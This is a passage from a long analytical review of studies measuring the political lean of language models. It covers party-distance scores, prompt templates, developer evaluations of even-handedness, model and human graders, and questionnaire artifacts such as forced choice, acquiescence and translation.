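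Averaging the published distances over groups of parties gives a slightly different result. In the table, the left group is the Left Party, the Greens and the Social Democrats, and the right group is the Moderates, the Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats.

| Model | Distance from left group | Distance from right group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.58 | 1.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.56 | 1.72 |
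| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.59 | 1.69 |
| Mistral Large | 1.55 | 1.71 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

Four models were closer to the left group by 0.10 to 0.16 points, the GPT model was about equally far from both, and Grok was closer to the right group by 0.13. The gaps were small but in the direction expected from other studies. Grok differed from the other models mainly on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it averaged 1.22, while the other five models averaged −0.03.

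Part of the apparent centrism comes from the scoring. No party's position is ever 0, so a model that wrote only neutral text would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest answers. The GPT model is close to this case, since it wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Its distances may depend more on how strongly the parties worded their positions than on its own politics.

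The texts also tended to support whatever was proposed. No model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals when the prompt was neutral. The five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 in favour of introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 in favour of repealing the Gender Recognition Act, though the two proposals point in opposite political directions. They even averaged 0.63 in favour of prison sentences for children. The prompts' wording may explain this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is already a request to argue for one side.

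This is another form of acquiescence, and it pulls a model's score towards the centre when the list includes proposals from both sides. The Swedish study is therefore only weak evidence that the lean has disappeared. Its result is also compatible with the American one because, as Bruinsma and colleagues point out, Swedish politics is generally further left than American politics.

### When the template takes a side

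In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) tested whether templates distort the measured lean by comparing 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from scratch, using real users' messages as examples. The prompts covered climate change, immigration, the adoption of AI and three international conflicts. Some asked for help with writing, some for information and some for an opinion, and the implied user was either neutral or on one side of the issue.

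Three people ranked sets of prompts by how likely it was that a real person had typed them. They ranked the real prompt first 39% of the time, the Claude-written prompt 36% and the templated prompt 25%, with ties allowed.

Chalkidis then gave both collections to GPT-5.4 mini and had three other models grade the answers from −2 to 2. The table shows the averages for neutral prompts on the two topics that divide left and right most clearly. Negative numbers mean a lean towards urgent climate action or more immigration.

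| Topic and request | Templated prompts | Prompts written by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, information | −1.63 | −0.39 |
| Climate, opinion | −1.03 | −0.30 |
| Climate, writing | −1.56 | −0.06 |
| Immigration, information | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Immigration, opinion | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| Immigration, writing | −0.46 | 0.00 |

Across all 18 combinations of topic and request, answers to the neutral templated prompts averaged 0.48 points from neutral, compared with 0.07 for answers to the prompts written by Claude. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference between the two methods. Chalkidis attributes the difference to the phrases that fill the blanks in the templates. In the neutral climate prompts, the phrase was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", and GPT-5.4 mini's answers apparently presupposed that the problem was serious.

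IssueBench may not have overstated the lean by the same amount, because Chalkidis wrote his own phrases for the blanks, while IssueBench's neutral versions can be as bare as "capitalism". Claude's prompts may also understate the lean, because Claude had instructions to make the neutral ones even-handed, and a request that sounds even-handed is likely to get an even-handed answer.

Responses to the one-sided prompts suggest that some of the lean remains even when prompts are better worded. When Claude's prompts asked for writing in favour of more immigration, GPT-5.4 mini's texts averaged −1.82, close to the end of the scale, compared with only 0.85 when they asked for writing in favour of restriction. The corresponding averages for climate change were −1.98 and 1.00. The model thus argued one side of each issue fully and the other with reservations, even though its answers to the neutral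 writing prompts showed almost no lean. The scientific evidence could explain some of the reservations on climate, but that explanation is harder to apply to immigration.

Researchers have also used templates for other subjects and purposes. Chalkidis cites Lim and Röttger (2026) among the studies that found geopolitical biases in language models. Preferring one country over another is not consistently left or right, so these findings add to the evidence for a left lean only where a country's political parties disagree about the same conflict.

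### Measuring one-sidedness

Several evaluations test whether a model treats both sides fairly, rather than how close it is to a party or a group of voters. In mid-2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six models and checked whether the answers contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and one answer contained only right-leaning ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, 70% of answers contained only left-leaning arguments. Google's Gemini was the exception. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes it as offering both perspectives.

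The Post's instructions limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view. The limit could explain why so many answers were one-sided, but not why those answers almost always leaned left. Some of the questions could have contributed to the lean. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territories for resources, which many conservatives would also oppose. The 80% figure therefore measures GPT-5.5's behaviour under unusual conditions, and it would probably be lower in ordinary conversations.

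The developers' own evaluations give much lower figures, partly because they define bias differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A grading model looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
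- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss politics without good reason

The scores run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the most biased. The worst results for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The scores don't show the direction of the bias, so a model that amplified conservatives' anger could get the same score as one that amplified liberals' anger. The only directional result is that charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative prompts did.

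OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT conversations aren't about politics. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones, so the estimate is of little use for judging how ChatGPT handles political questions.

Anthropic's evaluation measures "political even-handedness", which Fortune (2025) describes as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The test uses pairs of opposite requests. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, a model is asked to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and, separately, that it weakens healthcare. A model scores poorly if it writes at length for one side and only a single sentence for the other. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

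By October, Anthropic's even-handedness score for the three Claude 5.5 models was 99%, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) in The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site. The site also tested two of the models on 36 mirror-prompt pairs of its own, and a judge from another company found 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. This result is consistent with Anthropic's figure, but 36 pairs are too few to confirm it, since even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 90%.

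A model that handles paired requests evenly can still lean when a request takes no side. In the Swedish study, Grok followed instructions to argue for a proposal in 93% of cases and against one in 97%, roughly as often as the other models did, but its answers to neutral prompts differed from theirs on migration and gender. Chalkidis found the opposite pattern in GPT-5.4 mini, which was nearly neutral on neutral writing prompts but uneven when asked to take a side. A developer could therefore fix either problem without fixing the other.

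OpenAI built its evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, which complicates comparing scores over time. Bias scores may fall because the models have improved on the particular faults in the rubric, while a method that defines bias differently might still find a lean.

### Models as graders

Nearly every free-writing study uses a language model to score the texts, because a set of, say, 148,000 essays is too large for a research team to read. If the graders lean left themselves, this may bias the scores, though not necessarily in the direction critics expect. A grader that scored texts relative to its own left-of-centre position would label moderately left-wing texts as centrist, and the study would understate the lean. A grader that detected weaknesses only in right-wing arguments could make a different error, such as failing to flag one-sided left-wing texts.

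The risk depends on what the grader has to decide. Rozado's grader had to classify each recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, so the results depended on where it placed the centre. It labelled most of RightwingGPT's recommendations as right-leaning, so it wasn't labelling everything as left. But GPT-4o, the larger relative of this grader, was the fourth most left-leaning of the 20 models in his ranking. IssueBench's grader had the easier task of deciding whether a text was for or against an issue, and the partisan comparison then came from voters' opinions.

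Röttger and colleagues also checked their grader most thoroughly. Two of them labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on only 14. The team then tried 13 models with eight sets of instructions each and chose the combination that best matched the human labels. The chosen model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 0.77 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy that weights every category equally. The score rose to 0.88 when they ignored the difference between texts that were "only" and "mostly" on one side. The grader almost never mistook support for opposition, so its errors should affect the measured strength of a stance much more than its direction.

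Bruinsma and colleagues prepared 540 Swedish texts for a similar check but hadn't completed the human coding when they published. Until they do, grading errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash remain a possible explanation for some of their results. Gemini also comes from the same company as one of the six models it graded. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking to grade a set of models that included GPT-5 thinking itself.

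One remedy is to use graders from several companies. Chalkidis took a majority vote of DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, none of which shares a developer with the models he tested. The three graders agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on answers to templated prompts and 0.82 on answers to prompts written by Claude, where 1 is perfect agreement. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) used models from Anthropic and OpenAI to grade answers from 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts.

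Graders can also apply different standards of even-handedness, even when neither standard is a matter of left or right. Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 also graded responses to 250 prompts. Their grades differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

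Agreement between graders is evidence that they make few random mistakes, but it is weaker evidence that they place the centre correctly. If most language models lean left, three of them may agree closely while all placing the centre too far left. Checking for that requires judges who aren't language models, such as the more than 10,000 Americans who rated models' answers in the study that Stanford GSB describes.

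## Do human readers see the same lean?

In spring 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released a study in which ordinary Americans scored the models' answers, replacing the answer keys used in quizzes and the model graders used in most research on free writing. If these readers had found the answers balanced, the left lean reported in other studies might well have come from how those studies scored answers.

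### From pairs of answers to a slant score

The researchers asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on topics including the death penalty, school vouchers, birthright citizenship, tariffs and whether Russia is an ally. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that the team wanted answers like those typical users might see, so they asked respondents what else they would ask a model and added some of the suggestions to the study.

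Respondents compared pairs of anonymised answers from different models. Grimmer says in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that they decided which answer was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then the direction of the bias. The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 assessments from 10,007 people, an average of 18 each.

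Comparisons alone could only have ranked the models. The scale has a zero because readers were also asked about the direction of any slant and could answer "neither". A model's score is the average of its assessments, and a negative score means a slant towards the Democrats. If each Democratic assessment counted as −1, each Republican one as 1 and each "neither" as 0, then 25 Democratic, 8 Republican and 67 "neither" assessments would give a score of −0.17. The score reflects how often readers notice a slant and agree on its direction, so a text doesn't have to be far left to get a strongly negative score.

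### What the readers saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, readers perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's o3 had an average score of −0.17, and readers saw a left slant in its answers on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and readers saw a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and no slant on 21.

When the researchers grouped the models by company, OpenAI's had the strongest perceived slant, about four times as strong as Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

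Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker left slant in the models of seven. Those seven must include Google, DeepSeek or both, so the count apparently includes slants too small to distinguish from zero. Even so, Democrats, who had no partisan reason to complain about a left slant, perceived one in most of the companies' models.

Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* gives later results for major models released by late summer 2025. Again, all except Gemini looked noticeably left-leaning. Grok now ranked furthest left, although xAI's models had given the most conservative survey answers in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025). Democrats perceived a left slant in three of the five models compared, a smaller share than the earlier seven of eight companies. But one count is of models and the other of companies,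 so it isn't clear that Democrats' perceptions had changed.

### What changes when people do the scoring

Hall objects to developers using models to grade political bias, partly because the grades often differ from what Americans perceive. Grimmer told Fox Business that models could write more neutrally on request but couldn't assess bias the way the respondents did.

Models seem to be much better at recognising a party's arguments than at predicting whether a reader will find a whole answer slanted. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test that reused the study's questions. Schaul labelled by hand which side's arguments each answer contained, and an OpenAI model agreed with his labels in 98% of cases.

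Model graders can also exaggerate a left lean. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. Neither this kind of error nor a badly designed answer key can explain the ratings that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected from human respondents.

Human readers also misjudge bias. In *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), annotators identified the intended bias of slanted articles 75% of the time. If readers misjudge left-wing and right-wing texts equally often, their mistakes pull the average towards zero and make any lean look smaller than it is.

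### Thirty questions and one set of instructions

The readers judged answers that the models had all written under the same standing instructions. Schaul quotes his version, which set the 30-word limit, required a ninth-grade reading level, ruled out the first person and told the model not to give "the essay" a title. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked for longer answers but otherwise used the same instructions.

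*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tested how much these instructions matter. Its author repeated the Post's test on two models and removed the constraints in stages. The last stage also dropped questions about fringe positions, such as the one about conquering new territories. It kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

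| Conditions | GPT-5.5: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: the same |
|---|---|---|
| All of the Post's instructions | 80% (the Post's own figure) | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The second row is closest to the conditions of the 2025 study. The drop from that row to the third suggests that the remaining instructions made answers more one-sided. The author suspects the word "essay", since essays often argue for one position, but the differences between individual sentences of the instructions were within the margin of error. The models were also newer than those in the original study, and other models graded the answers. The readers may therefore have seen more slant than the same models would have shown without the instructions, but how much more is unknown.

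The last stage left 95 answers from each model, which at five answers per question is 19 of the 30 questions. By the essay's criterion, the other 11 don't represent a real division between the parties. The readers' scores also depend on those 11 questions, but this can't explain o3's result. Even if all 11 were among the 27 topics on which readers perceived a left slant, readers would still have perceived one on 16 of the remaining 19.

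Another 10,000 respondents would make the scores for these answers more precise, but only new questions could show whether the slant extends to other topics. The study also can't show how answers change with the user, because its prompts came from an unnamed user. The Algorithms+Elections Project found that when ChatGPT could draw on people's earlier conversations, its answers moved about 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

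### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also told models to take a neutral stance and had respondents rate the results. Respondents, especially Republicans, perceived less slant in these answers. They also thought the answers were better and were more likely to say they would consider using the model.

For example, readers perceived an Alibaba model's answer about the death penalty as left-leaning. The answer supported abolition because the death penalty allows no second chance, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Neutral answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often.

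The experiment is good evidence that the readers were responding to the text. If they had assumed that all AI is left-wing, changing the wording should have made little difference. The experiment also shows that the perceived lean is easy to reduce, so it isn't a fixed property of a model.

But hedging may make an answer look neutral without changing which side the model favours. In the LessWrong replication, 16% of GPT-5.5's final 95 answers gave only left-leaning arguments, but 73% showed at least some preference for the left when two stronger models graded them more strictly. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 0% and 29%. Readers could disagree about whether many of these answers are balanced, depending on whether they look for missing arguments or at the conclusion.

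Hall's later data suggest readers value balance for its own sake. Democrats and Republicans each rated answers slanted towards their own side higher than other respondents did, but both groups and independents rated answers without a slant much higher.

### Could both parties misplace the centre?

Research on news coverage predicts that partisans will disagree about slant. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut. Each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect.

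If the same effect applies to chatbots, Republicans should overstate a left slant and Democrats should understate it, or even perceive a right slant in a neutral text. In the 2025 study, Republicans perceived more left slant than Democrats did, which fits this prediction. But Democrats also perceived some left slant, and their ratings are more informative because partisan suspicion can't explain them.

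This argument assumes that the two parties' ideas of neutral lie on either side of the centre. If Democrats' idea of neutral is two steps left of centre and Republicans' is two steps right, an answer three steps left of centre will look one step left to Democrats and five steps left to Republicans. But if both groups' ideas of neutral were three steps further right, a centrist answer would get the same ratings. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether an answer leans left or is centrist and both groups' ideas of neutral have shifted right.

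Such a shift could happen if readers judge slant by recalling which party usually holds a view. One of the study's questions was whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". Readers of both parties might associate academic freedom with Democrats, even though many conservatives support it.

But a misplaced midpoint can't easily explain the differences between models. The same population of readers judged o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same questions, so an error in their idea of the centre should have affected both scores. Readers also rated an Amazon Nova answer about the death penalty as fairly right-slanted, so they didn't see every answer as left-slanted. The evidence that o3 is to the left of Gemini is therefore stronger than the evidence that either model is to the left of a centre defined independently of these readers.

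### Accurate answers that look slanted

An answer can also look partisan because one party disputes the facts. The LessWrong essay gives tariffs as an example. Many Republicans used to cite the evidence that tariffs do harm, but since Donald Trump changed the party's position, the same evidence can look left-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* similarly objects that some of the right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus.

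Westwood, Grimmer and Hall don't believe this explains their results. They argue that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts can't settle, and that members of both parties perceived slant across many topics. The point about values is persuasive for the death penalty but less so for tariffs. The agreement between the parties is weaker support than it seems, because a Democrat can believe a statement and still recognise it as something Democrats tend to say.

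Gemini's results are better evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided a left slant on 24 of the 30 topics. If accurate answers to these questions had to look left-wing, its answers on those topics would have to be inaccurate or evasive. Evasion is possible, since Hall recalls that in 2024 an earlier Gemini wouldn't say whether Hitler had done more harm to society than Elon Musk's memes. But on a question like whether to keep the death penalty, a model can describe both positions without hiding any facts.

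When Harrison interviewed Hall, the researchers had not yet tested questions with clear factual answers, but Hall said they planned to. He thought readers might perceive bias even in an answer that sounded purely factual.

### Perception as the thing to measure

Hall argues that contested political questions have no ground truth from which to measure bias, and that users' perceptions determine whether they trust AI on politics. He and his co-authors told Fox Business that, whatever the reasons, "the models look left-slanted to users by default." On this view, a midpoint that both parties share can't be misplaced, because readers' judgement is the reference point. But Hall accepts that some facts and principles should outweigh perception.

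This position makes the study's main claim hard to dispute but limits what it can confirm. Readers' ratings and voters' opinions are different reference points. According to Gallup polls that Schaul cites, most Americans support the death penalty, so an answer that gives both sides equal weight is to the left of majority opinion, even though it will probably look neutral to readers.

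## Could the format and wording of questions produce the agreement?

Human ratings don't depend on the format of a questionnaire, but much of the other evidence for a left lean does. In a typical study, a researcher shows a model a ready-made political statement and lets it choose from only a few answers. Small changes to this procedure can move a score by several points, so critics doubt that the scores mean much.

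But an unstable score isn't always biased. A flaw that moves scores left in some studies and right in others makes it harder for the studies to agree. To explain a left-leaning consensus, a flaw must push scores left on most instruments, so the direction of each error matters more than its size. Only a flaw that pushes this consistently belongs to s, the shared artifact.

### Making the model choose

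*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* reviews 12 earlier studies that gave language models the Political Compass Test. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers, none of which is neutral.

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the 62 statements and the four options but didn't tell them to choose one. Three of the four GPT models and the open model Zephyr never gave a usable answer, and the fourth GPT model gave only one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had reported similar results in a 2023 blog post, *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, after testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand. The most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, answered about three quarters of the statements. Röttger's team read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion. It argued for both sides in 63, argued for one side in 22,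 and refused outright in only 6.

They then added pressure in stages, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother. GPT-3.5 gave usable answers at least 80% of the time under this pressure. GPT-4 still gave almost none, and the Llama 2 models stopped complying once the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

Röttger and colleagues argue that if researchers have to force a model to take a side, they can't infer much about the model from the side it takes. This is a good objection to treating forced answers as a model's true opinions, but it doesn't explain why those answers lean left. Forcing can exaggerate a lean. Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer a probability of 55% on each of 62 statements. A researcher who records only the most probable answer will report that the model is left-wing on all of them, but the model already had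 a slight preference for the left before the forcing.

Removing the answer options is a better way to find the direction of the error. Röttger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write texts, such as blog posts and opinion pieces, that took a clear stance on each statement, and GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in its written texts. No statement changed from disagreement to agreement. Most changes on social statements made the models more libertarian, while most changes on economic statements moved them to the right.

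The economic result suggests that forced choice exaggerates the left lean, but it rests on few statements. The published percentages correspond to 4 of 6 changes for GPT-3.5 and 7 of 10 for Mistral. Chatterjee found the opposite shift in newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. These models' economic scores were 0.65 points further left when they wrote a reply before choosing an option than when they chose directly. When Qwen models also reasoned at length first, the difference was 1.91 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the formats, and the smaller difference could be due to chance. Still, the two studies together give no reason to think forced choice always pushes answers left.

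### Missing answers

Researchers can drop a refusal or count it as neutral. If a model answers 40 of 62 statements with an average score of −1 (left) and declines the other 22, its overall score is −1 when refusals are dropped and about −0.65 when they count as zero. The score is left of center either way. Dropping refusals could create a left lean only if the model mainly declined questions it would have given right-wing answers to.

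Recent models refuse too few questions to change their scores much. Törnberg and Schimmel discarded 6.8% of the answers in the first phase of their study, or about four answers on a 62-item test. A model that scored −1.1 on their scale from −2 to 2 would still score −0.9 if all four missing answers were as right-wing as possible. Refusals were a much bigger problem with GPT-4, yet the average scores of models from 2024 and late 2025 are almost the same.

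### Rewording the question

Röttger and colleagues also tested ten versions of the line that introduces each statement, such as one asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". Mistral's coordinates ranged from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), and GPT-3.5's from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both gaps are wider than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral to 14. Even so, every version placed both models in the libertarian-left quadrant. Sakhawat and colleagues tried near-synonymous opening lines on newer models and found a smaller effect.

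Rewording the statements may matter more. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran the English Political Compass through a machine translator into German and back, which altered 53 of the 62 statements. Four of their five models then scored 0.9 to 2.5 points further right on economics. Hartmann and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 looked much more centrist on a negated version of the test.

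The official wording of the Political Compass may therefore exaggerate the lean. Levy Yeyati and colleagues don't treat their result as purely an effect of wording, because they collected the two sets of answers in separate sessions. The shift is also too small to account for the whole score. Mistral Large was the model closest to the economic centre in English, at −4.87, and even the largest shift would leave it at −2.4. Exaggeration from one test's wording is part of b(k), the error specific to that method, so it can't explain left-leaning results on other questionnaires.

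### The order and labels of the options

A model may favour whichever option comes first, or the letter A, regardless of the option's content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave dozens of models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. Once the researchers randomised the order, the answers were close to uniformly random.

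In a study that compares models with human groups, a model that answers at random will seem to resemble the group whose answers are spread most evenly over the options, and a researcher could mistake the resemblance for a political affinity. Which group that is depends on the questions, so the error has no fixed political direction. On a test whose designer sets the zero point, random answers score near the centre.

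Chatterjee designed a study to remove these effects. The team tested eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other prompt features. The combinations included four arrangements of the options, chosen so that the score of a model that always picks the first option, or always the same letter, averages exactly zero.

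The researchers then counted how often a model's most probable answer pointed libertarian-left. A model that ignores the content of the statements would score 50%, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, did so on both axes. Gemma 3 27B scored 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social axis, and Qwen3 32B scored 67% and 69%. In both families, larger models generally leaned more consistently. Habits tied to the order and labels of the options therefore hide a lean rather than create one, and the smallest model looks centrist only because its answers have little to do with the statements.

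### Agreeing with everything

Acquiescence is a more serious candidate, and its direction depends on whether agreement is more often the left-wing or the right-wing answer. In Törnberg and Schimmel's coding of the Political Compass, agreement is the right-wing answer to 36 statements and the left-wing answer to 20, and six statements aren't political. "Agree" is worth one point on their scale, so a model that always answers "agree" scores (36 − 20) / 62, or about +0.26, which is right of centre. A model that always answers "strongly agree" scores about +0.52.

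The six models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study scored between −0.42 and −1.23. If those models tend to agree with statements regardless of content, the test has understated their left lean. But Törnberg and Schimmel counted the statements and did not measure that tendency.

An experiment in Chatterjee's study supports the predicted direction. One version of the prompt told models to accept the premise of each statement. With this version, all 12 model set-ups tested in chat scored more authoritarian, by 0.59 to 3.12 points, and 11 of the 12 also scored more right-wing on economics, by up to 0.81 points. Average agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by 1.32 steps on the four-step answer scale.

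Models may instead tend to disagree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier evidence of acquiescence in language models, but *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions in English. Braun compared neutral questions, such as whether a contract clause is "valid" or "void", with versions that asked whether the clause was valid. GPT-4o chose the second option 37% of the time in the neutral version and gave the equivalent answer, "no", 63% of the time in the yes-or-no version.

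Braun attributes this to a preference for the word "no", but his counts better fit a tendency to reject whatever the question proposes. When he asked models whether they *disagreed* that a clause was valid, GPT-4o answered "yes" 57% of the time, again well above the 37% in the neutral version, and the other four models also rejected the proposed answer more often than in that version. The tendency may not extend to political statements, because all the texts were legal ones and the German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

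A tendency to disagree would push Political Compass scores to the left. A model that always answered "disagree" would score −0.26, and one that always answered "strongly disagree" would score −0.52. That would be enough to explain the score of Llama 4 Maverick, the least left-leaning model in Törnberg and Schimmel's study at −0.42, but not the scores of the other five models, which were all −1.10 or lower.

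The same habits have the opposite effect on the voting-advice questionnaires that Ceron and colleagues collected from seven European countries, because left-wing and centrist parties tend to agree with the statements and right-wing parties tend to disagree. The table compares the two instruments with the score that Faulborn and colleagues used, which gives left-wing and right-wing statements equal weight.

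| Answer to every statement | Political Compass | Voting-advice questionnaires | Faulborn and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Right of centre | Closer to left-wing and centrist parties | Zero |
| Disagree | Left of centre | Closer to right-wing parties | Zero |

Neither agreeing too often nor disagreeing too often could make a model lean left on all three questionnaires, yet researchers have found left-leaning models with each one. A model might agree too often on one questionnaire and disagree too often on another, but it would have to switch in the right direction each time.

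Chatterjee reconstructed the Political Compass's secret scoring by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the test's website. Agreement moves the economic score left on half of the 18 economic statements and right on the other half, so giving the same answer to every statement leaves that score at about zero. On the social axis, agreement moves the score one way for 31 statements and the other way for 12, and a constant answer shifts it by 4.36 points. Chatterjee describes always disagreeing as the authoritarian pattern, but that label probably belongs to always agreeing, because most of the social statements express authoritarian views, such as support for the death penalty. A habit of rejecting statements could therefore make a model look libertarian, but it couldn't produce the economic lean, which has stronger evidence behind it than the libertarian one.

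When Röttger and colleagues removed the answer options, all the changes were from agreement to disagreement. Agreement is mostly the authoritarian answer on the social axis, so such changes will usually make a model look more libertarian even if its politics stay the same.

### Answers that survive every test

Ceron and colleagues tried to remove all of these errors at once. They used 239 policy statements from the voting-advice questionnaires, with three paraphrases of each, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. They gave these to six models with six instructions, swapped the order of the answer labels, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They counted only answers that stayed consistent throughout. A model that agreed with everything would fail the negation test, so acquiescence can't explain the answers that remained.

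The models had much more trouble with negation than with paraphrase. The researchers measured consistency with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means identical answers, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and negative numbers mean answers tend to reverse. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 on paraphrases, about the same as six students who took a sample of the questionnaire (0.90). On negated statements, where consistent answers should reverse, it scored −0.36, compared with −0.69 for the students. No other model did better on negation, and the two smallest, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, did no better than random answers on the negated and reversed statements.

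Among the answers that passed, the models still matched left-wing parties best. They did so even on the statements they disagreed with, although right-wing parties disagree more often. For those statements, Llama 2 70B had a match rate of 10% with left-wing parties, 5% with centrist ones and 2.5% with right-wing ones. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the left lean is reliable only for models with at least 20 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. All the models tested are now several generations old, and the team used only English translations.

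The lean also varied by policy area. The larger models supported environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, which are mostly left-wing positions. But they supported law and order, usually a right-wing cause, and had no clear position on migration. An artifact that pushed every answer to the left would not produce this pattern. The law-and-order result is somewhat less certain, because the annotators who sorted statements into policy areas agreed least about that area.

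Scores from different questionnaires depend partly on their mix of topics. A questionnaire with many items about welfare and the environment will show a stronger left lean than one about policing and migration, even if the model answers every item consistently. If designers generally favour the first group of topics, their questionnaires could share an artifact that rewording the items would not remove.

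### The language of the questionnaire

Most of the early studies ran in English, so the lean could in principle be specific to English rather than a general property of the models. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass, four times each. The table shows the economic scores, where negative numbers mean left.

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
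|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

GPT-3.5 was almost centrist in French, but every score was left of zero, and three of the four newer models were further left in French than in English. On the social axis, 14 of the 15 scores were libertarian, and the exception was GPT-3.5 in French. Language has a large effect on individual scores, but not always in the same direction.

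The language of the questions affects comparisons between models even more. The five models form ten pairs, and the order reversed in four or five of them when the researchers switched from English to Spanish or French. Some of the models were so close that their order might have changed in a second English session too.

A poor translation could also cause such differences. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore made new Spanish and French versions with the translation program DeepL. Twelve of the 13 differences between languages that had been robust to the choice of statements remained robust and kept their direction. When the team used a second test, the Political Coordinates Test from IDRlabs, scores again depended on the language, but the pattern of differences between models changed.

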